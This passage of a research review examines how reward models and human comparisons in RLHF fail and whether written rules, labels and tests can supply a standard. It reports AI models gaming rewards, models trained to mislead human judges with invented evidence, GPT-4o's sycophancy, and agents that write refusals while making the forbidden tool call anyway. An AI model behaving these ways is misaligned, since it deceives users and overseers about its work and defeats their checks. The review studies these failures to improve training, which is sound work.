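Because the gold model was also a reward model, the curves measure how much quality is lost when one learned score approximates another. They don't measure any difference between what raters choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that people judged summaries to be worse under heavy optimisation, so the fall isn't just a product of the artificial set-up.

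### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They assume that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then no method can improve average quality by more than

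σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. A policy that may not move far can't use much information, and M comparisons can contain information about at most 2M responses.

Suppose K is large and every response is relevant, so p is 1. A method could then gain at most about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000. Doubling the limit for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

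Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could achieve. For the smallest of these models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the √(log M) curve when the labels contained random mistakes. The gains clearly flatten out in these experiments, but the exact shape of the curve is less clear.

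The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but a neural network can generalise to similar responses. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model. They leave tests with human raters and full training to later work. If their rule holds in those settings, the amount a developer can let the policy drift grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons collected.

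### Fresh comparisons, drift penalties and ensembles

Defenders of preference-based training can reply that nobody should fit a reward model once and then optimise it without limit. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. The higher rate early on gave the reward model a good start, and the later comparisons let it adapt to new behaviour.

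Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model for each round, the final gold score should be higher than after a single round by β × d × log k. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round. It implies that fresh comparisons reduce the losses from unfamiliar behaviour but not those from ordinary noise.

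Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model, again with a large reward model as the rater. After a single round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below the starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round of training restarted from the original language model.

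Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the dataset was larger. But using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so it must also have helped that they were recent. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Continuing from the previous round's policy was much riskier. Over-optimised policies were hard to repair, and this method's average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Fresh comparisons can train a reward model to score a trick low, but by then the policy may no longer produce the varied responses it needs to learn something better.

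The drift penalty helped less in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it. The penalty mainly made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. Stopping early is useful, but a developer has to know when real quality peaks, and the learned score keeps rising past that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

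A third remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a response must score well on all or most of them. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same narrow set of clips may share the same gap. Christiano and colleagues were already averaging three reward models when their Pong player learned not to score points. In Wolf and colleagues' main tests, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging them or using the lowest of their scores did nearly as well as combining all the data.

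These experiments support the defenders' claim that over-optimisation is manageable when the rater is reliable. The simulated rater applied the same standard in every round, no matter how convincing the policy's behaviour became.

### Training that convinces people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and tested both with human judges. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer or ten to assess a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

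| What training rewarded | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: a score learned from Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Answers: a score learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

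Approval rose in all three cases, but the models gave correct answers barely more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change can't be due to harder questions. With the second reward, judges did worse than chance.

The trained models were better at defending mistakes, with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied on their own small tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the faults they missed.

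Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their output was correct. Those models improved and misled people far less when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Only the first row of the table used a reward learned from comparisons. In the third row, the two tests replaced human judgement because the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. The three-minute limit probably affected the results too, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and few people could read that much carefully in the time. Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now several years old. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how often current models mislead people who have time to check.

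They do expose a weakness in the case for fresh comparisons. If the people supplying new comparisons become easier to fool with each round, the new data may reinforce the mistakes. A direct test would combine the two designs, using several rounds of fresh comparisons from real people on questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters don't. The defenders' remedy would work for that kind of task if accuracy kept rising along with approval, but not if only approval rose, however many comparisons the raters made. Researchers would need to repeat the test with stronger models, because Gao and colleagues thought theirs were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

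### The GPT-4o update

A commercial system went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further.

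Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

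OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

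This case is limited evidence about comparisons, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, OpenAI changed several things at once, and it published no measurements that would separate their effects. The case is more informative about testing. OpenAI had added users' approval to the rewards and then relied partly on users' approval to decide whether the result was good. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests could pass that test. The expert testers did sense a problem, which gives some support to the view that people can recognise bad behaviour they haven't defined, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the numbers.

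### From conversations to agents

Comparisons of conversations may also fail to cover what a model does as an agent, when it can use tools to run programs, change files or send messages. Suppose a user asks a model to delete records that it should protect. Two versions of the model both reply that they can't, but one deletes the records anyway. A rater who sees only the replies has no reason to prefer either version.

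*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour. A model that consistently refused certain requests as a chatbot committed many more violations on the same requests when it had tools, and it sometimes wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. The proposed explanation is that safety training shapes the model's text more than its choice of tools. This is plausible, but developers usually combine training on comparisons with training on example answers, and these results don't separate their effects.

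A 2025 Anthropic experiment tested RLHF more directly. According to a summary quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, which led it to behave badly more generally. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks. Using a wider variety of RLHF prompts was one of three remedies that worked.

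That experiment shows that RLHF on conversations can appear to repair a model without repairing its behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that comparisons make agents unsafe, because the bad behaviour came from the programming rewards. More varied prompts worked, which also supports the defenders, because it suggests that the failure came from what the training covered and not from RLHF itself.

Comparisons can train agents directly. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, applied direct preference optimisation to four models that their developers had already trained for safety. The tasks involved legitimate requests that an agent could carry out in a risky way. After a first stage of training for safety, a second stage for helpfulness removed only 16% of the safety improvement. For instance, if the first stage had raised a safety score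 from 50 to 75, the second would have lowered it to 71.

*ClawSafety* (2026) cites this result in support of the hypothesis that safety in chats doesn't fully carry over to agents, though the support is indirect. Plaut had expected the models to start out safe, yet the first stage changed their behaviour far more than the second did, which suggests that the developers' earlier training had left much to improve. But the 84% figure measures whether safety training on agent tasks survives further training on agent tasks, not whether training on chats prepares a model for them.

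To test whether learning from conversations also makes a model safe with tools, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same number of comparisons. One copy would learn only from conversations, another only from records of tool use, and the third from a mixture. The researchers would then give all three the same requests, with and without tools, and check what the tools actually did. If the copy trained on conversations were as safe with tools as the others, raters could keep judging short replies. Otherwise, they would have to compare whole sequences of actions, which take longer to read and may have effects that the record doesn't include.

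## Whether written rules and checks supply the missing standard

To find out whether a response is acceptable, and not only whether it beats another, developers can have raters label single responses, write principles for a judge to apply, or run a program that checks the answer. These methods provide some of the information that comparisons leave out, but somebody still has to decide what counts as acceptable.

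### Labels with a zero point

The simplest addition is to ask the rater one more question. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. A second network, the cost model, learned to assign higher costs to more harmful responses. Its loss has two parts. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the cost of the more harmful response in each pair above the cost of the other. The second treats each safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. This pushes the costs of unsafe responses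 above 0 and the costs of safe responses below it.

Adding 100 to every cost would not change the loss on the comparisons, but it would raise the loss on a typical safe response by nearly 100. The labels therefore rule out this shift, and three sets of instructions for mixing bleach with acid would all get costs above zero. Rho and Lee's option to reject every response works in the same way, except that their raters chose the threshold, whereas Dai and colleagues defined it with a list.

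Training raises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm subtracts λ × cost from the reward, and increases λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Before the second and third rounds, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful than the original, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons between the two.

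Two further tests help to show what the labels contributed. In one, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference between the first round's responses, and the team trained a model on these preferences in the conventional way. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. In the other, the team used a safety classifier's output as the cost, without comparisons of harm, and this also reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The labels seem to set the line between harmful and harmless responses, while the comparisons rank responses on the same side of it. GPT-4 judged both tests, so they are weaker evidence than the crowdworkers' labels.

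The line between safe and unsafe is not exact, since a cost model trained on data from all three rounds agreed with crowdworkers on only 86% of test responses. The limit also applies only to the average cost. Two responses with costs of −3 and 2 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of pitfall "safety compensation". The helpfulness score still has no meaningful zero, so a developer can't tell from the two scores whether a safe response is useful.

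Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can undo the labels. When crowdworkers compare two harmless responses, one has to count as more harmful, which raises its cost. Pandit and colleagues construct an example with five responses, and so five labels but ten possible comparisons, in which a safe response gets a positive cost.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because a single set of scores can satisfy all the labels and all the comparisons if crowdworkers rank every safe response as less harmful than every unsafe one. For instance, three safe responses could have costs of −3, −2 and −1. Dai and colleagues' published loss also counts both labels in every pair, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels. Errors can still arise because a neural network can't set each response's score independently. In one of Pandit and colleagues'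 examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply says it can't be done without a lockpick. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this harmless reply a cost of 0.80, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to keywords.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model learns from labels alone and agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier did worse, but the two teams used different data and each was testing its own method. The labelling rule, which matters more for the question of a standard, counts a response as unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intention. This rule would give a definite answer to people who disagree about whether a model should explain lock-picking, but only because its writers had already taken a side on that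 question.

### Principles for whoever compares

A label shows which response a rater preferred but not why, so written principles can add reasons, or at least instructions. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels of harm. People supplied a short list of principles, and a language model used them to choose between responses. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices instead of on human raters' choices.

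The principles therefore guided the comparisons rather than replacing them, and the reward model still learned only which response was better. The paper gives two advantages of the principles: people can read them, and developers can change the objective without collecting new human labels. Neither advantage depends on having a zero point.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) argues that such principles are too general, because an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what is harmful. Human raters have the same difficulty when their instructions are vague. In one experiment at OpenAI, some raters favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

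Mu and colleagues began with a policy that sorts requests into categories and gives each category a type of response. The model should refuse some requests briefly, refuse others with sympathy, and comply with the rest. They then broke the policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgemental language. A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number, φ. The total reward is

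helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each w is the weight of one proposition. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to instructions for a burglary and 0 to a refusal. If the rules add 1 point for refusing and subtract 2 for complying, both responses total 1, and training favours neither. The weights have to be large enough for the total to follow the policy.

The team fitted the weights to reproduce rankings that came from the policy instead of from human judges. For a request that should be refused, a language model might write one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a scolding tone, and one response with the forbidden content, and the policy determines their order. Researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions.

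On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and training on human feedback scored 91.7, but a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. Mu and colleagues report that their method was about as safe as human feedback but refused far fewer harmless requests, which accounts for most of its advantage. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model they tried judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

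In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, a written rule determines every preference. A language model first labelled 2,400 answers to legal questions, recording whether each attempted a reply and, if so, whether the supplied documents supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. Where the documents contained the answer to the question, the rule compared two answers on those four points in that order, and the first point on which they differed decided the winner.

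An answer that the documents fully supported therefore beat one that they supported only partly, even if the first was wrong and the second was correct. That ranking is a judgement about what matters in legal work, and the researchers accept that other rules would make different trade-offs. When other language models labelled the same answers, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. This is evidence that the models applied the rule in similar ways, but they may still have applied it incorrectly, since no legal expert checked the labels.

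The researchers then lost part of their standard when they converted the labels, which recorded whether an answer was supported and correct, into comparisons that recorded only which answer did better.

A developer can write a clear rule and still train a model that hasn't learned it, because the comparisons can also teach something unintended. In this case, length was mixed up with quality, since preferred refusals were often shorter than the unsupported answers they beat, while complete answers could be longer than incomplete ones. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on these comparisons raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When the researchers rewrote refusals and bad answers to make the lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8%.

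Some developers' texts cover many subjects. Edelman and colleagues group constitutional AI with OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and call the approach "values-as-text". They object that the approach doesn't explain what values are or how they fit together, and that it relies on a language model to interpret the words. They list several bad results, including automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, and vague principles that developers have to keep patching when new cases arise.

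Rule-based rewards partly supply the missing standard. Mu and colleagues found that language models classify more accurately when asked about one specific feature, such as an apology, than when asked to apply a whole policy. Narrow questions leave less to interpretation, but they also cover less. Some rules still require judgment. For example, a rule against slurs with an exception for reclaiming them needs a judge who can tell the two uses apart.

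### Tests, rubrics and labelled examples

A program can sometimes do the judging. It can run a model's code on examples with known results, or check the model's solution to an equation against the right one. The reward can then be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike a comparison, this reward records whether the answer succeeded. OpenAI used correctness as one of its rewards for GPT-4o.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines such checks with judgements by AI models to train a model that writes code for web interfaces. The model loses points for errors found by a compiler and by a program that looks for common coding faults. One AI judge reads the code and can penalise up to three lines by 0.1 to 0.3 each, and another looks at a screenshot of the result. However, the researchers still used comparisons to measure how well the training had worked, with an AI judge choosing between pairs of outputs.

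In *RLAnything* (2026), a language model also writes the tests. This makes tests easy to produce, but each test is only as good as the model's understanding of the task.

Where no program can check the result, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies to one output at a time. The rubric in *World-Gymnast* (2026) has a single criterion. GPT-4o looks at pictures from a robot's attempt at a task and gives 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 if it didn't. These scores have a zero point, but the rubric only repeats the instruction, so whether a cloth left half on the shelf counts as "put away" depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

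People can also set a pass mark without writing criteria. For *ENPIRE* (2026), researchers wanted a program to detect whether a robot had fastened a zip tie. They recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, labelled them, and specified how accurate and fast the program had to be. An AI coding agent then built it, testing versions against the labelled recordings. This supports the defenders of recognition, because people conveyed a standard through examples, although they labelled each attempt as a success or failure rather than comparing attempts.

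The agent could study its failures on the recordings, but it could not train on them or change how the program was scored. These precautions are sensible because a model can exploit a check like any other reward. The programming models in Wen and colleagues' study and in Anthropic's 2025 experiment did this.

Better tests would help with that, but not with qualities that no test covers. *BigCodeArena* (2025) accepts that test results may stand in for a reward, but argues that they miss much of what matters in real use. It collected 4,700 human votes between programs that people could run and try.

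### Backflips from written instructions

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers took two hours to write a reward function for Hopper's backflip. Six years later, in *Text2Reward*, the language model GPT-4 wrote one from a short instruction and a description, in code, of the robot's parts and sensor readings. Trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on reward functions written this way, Hopper completed a backflip in all 100 test runs and a front flip in 99.

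The researchers watched the videos and agreed among themselves which runs had succeeded, without outside judges. The language model had replaced the comparisons and the hand-written formula, but people still had to recognise a backflip.

Instructions can leave out things that people notice only afterwards. When researchers told a four-legged robot to lie down, they didn't specify which way up it should be. Someone watched the result and said which way the torso should face, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. This correction took one sentence, whereas a rater who could only choose between clips would have needed many choices to make the same point.

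A newer study, *MimicAgent* (Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2026), had less success with rewards written by a language model. It tested Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and co-workers introduced in 2023. For each movement, a language model wrote 80 reward programs over five rounds. Eureka trained a policy on each program and kept the one whose policy did best on a separate measure of success. No such measure existed for the new movements that Nayak and colleagues wanted from a four-legged robot with wheels, so they wrote one by hand for each movement. The measure for a side flip, for example, checked whether the robot completed the turn in the air and finished upright.

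Nayak and colleagues then asked 57 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the videos matched the descriptions. Their own method's front and side flips each scored 3.5 points higher than Eureka's, so Eureka's flips can't have averaged more than 1.5. Eureka did better on one movement, a spin that gradually dies down, scoring 4.3 against 2.6. These results don't contradict *Text2Reward*, because Nayak and colleagues were testing a rival method and their robot has 16 motors where Hopper has three. But they show that a sound measure of success may not be enough, because if none of the 80 rewards produces a flip, the search can only keep the least bad one.

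Nayak and colleagues' own method asks the language model to describe the movement instead of the reward. The model writes a program that sets out where the body and feet should be at each moment, and training rewards the robot for following it. Automatic checks reject impossible movements, such as feet that pass through the floor, and the model gets up to three chances to repair its program. The researchers tried this with 65 movements and also checked by eye whether each planned movement fitted its description:

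| Language model | Passed the automatic checks | Matched the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 87% |

The stronger models narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The same checks apply to every movement, so a tidy, physically plausible movement can pass even if it is not the one requested.

The reward for following the plan also had a gap. Four of the 51 movements that went on to training failed, and all four involved flight or turning on the spot. In these cases, a robot could have earned 96.5% to 99.3% of the full reward by copying the leg movements while staying where it was. The reward depended mainly on where the feet were relative to the body, which hardly changes if the body never leaves the ground. Some of the failed plans were also physically impossible because they kept the robot in the air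 for too long, which further favoured staying in place.

Other researchers still use comparisons, but to choose between written rewards. In *REvolve* (2024), a language model writes reward functions, and people compare pairs of videos showing the resulting behaviour. In each round, ten evaluators judge 20 pairs each, and their preferences guide the next set of reward functions. People can read the resulting reward, but they still judge the behaviour by watching it.

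An AI model can also judge the robot's behaviour in place of a person. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024) reports that feedback from a model that interprets images worked about as well as human feedback when robots learned to imitate movements from videos. But *PhySA* (2026) found that such models appeared to mistake energetic limb movements for confident walking. Training a robot to score well with them would make it jerkier, the opposite of what its designers wanted.

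Comparisons have become quicker to collect. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers judged whole groups of clips at once, collected 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, and used them to train Hopper to do a double backflip. Comparisons are still a practical way to teach a backflip, although written rewards have made them less necessary.

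### Who interprets the rules, and who writes them

Critics of written standards can object that somebody still has to decide whether a refusal is judgemental or a robot is lying down. If that decision takes the same unstated sense of what is right that raters use, the written rule still depends on an unstated standard. This objection applies to some extent to both the legal labels and the one-line robot rubric.

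Moving the problem into written rules and checks can make it smaller. It is easier to judge whether a response contains an apology than whether it is good, and researchers can measure how often a grader answers the apology question correctly. They can also correct a written rule in one place, whereas with comparisons, changing their minds about suicide hotlines might mean finding every affected judgement and collecting it again. Even separating helpfulness from harm made a small difference in Dai and colleagues' work, where crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% on an overall preference.

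Improving the rules doesn't settle who should write them. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and they treat its design as outside their subject. Their method applies a standard that has to come from elsewhere, just as the contractors in 2017 took theirs from an instruction sheet. Outsiders can at least read and dispute a written policy, provided the developer publishes it and the trained model follows it.

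Kazeev and Phan try to limit this dependence on the writers by tying their minimum standard of honesty and lawfulness to outside checks. But when rules conflict, they too have to argue for an order of priority. European law can require a search service to leave out certain facts about a person, which counts as misleading under their definition of honesty. No forecasting score or legal index could have supplied the distinction they draw, which permits the omission, with as much disclosure as the law allows, but not a false statement.

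The hardest objection to answer is probably that checks cover too little. A program can verify a sum and perhaps a dose, but not whether a reply to a bereaved person is tactful. Most of these methods therefore leave part of the work to comparisons. Dai and colleagues use labels to limit harm and comparisons to improve helpfulness within that limit, and Mu and colleagues add their rules to a reward model trained on comparisons. This division is sensible if people can write down the important limits, but it fails if the worst behaviour is of a kind that nobody thought to list. A rater who simply notices that something is wrong would be most useful in that case.

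Researchers could find out how much a written policy contributes to the standard without training a model. They would give the same policy to several groups of people who had never met, and ask each group whether a set of new responses was acceptable. Other groups would judge the same responses without the policy. If the groups with the policy agreed much more often than the groups without it, even on cases unlike the policy's examples, the policy would be supplying a standard. If they agreed only on cases similar to the examples, the standard would be coming mostly from the readers.

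In a second experiment, the people who wrote the policy would decide several hundred difficult cases and keep their decisions secret. Developers would train one model on labels raters assigned under the policy, another on comparisons raters made under it, and a third on a grader's answers to specific propositions, spending the same amount of human time on each. Checking the models against the secret decisions would show which model agreed with them most often, but not whether the decisions themselves were right.
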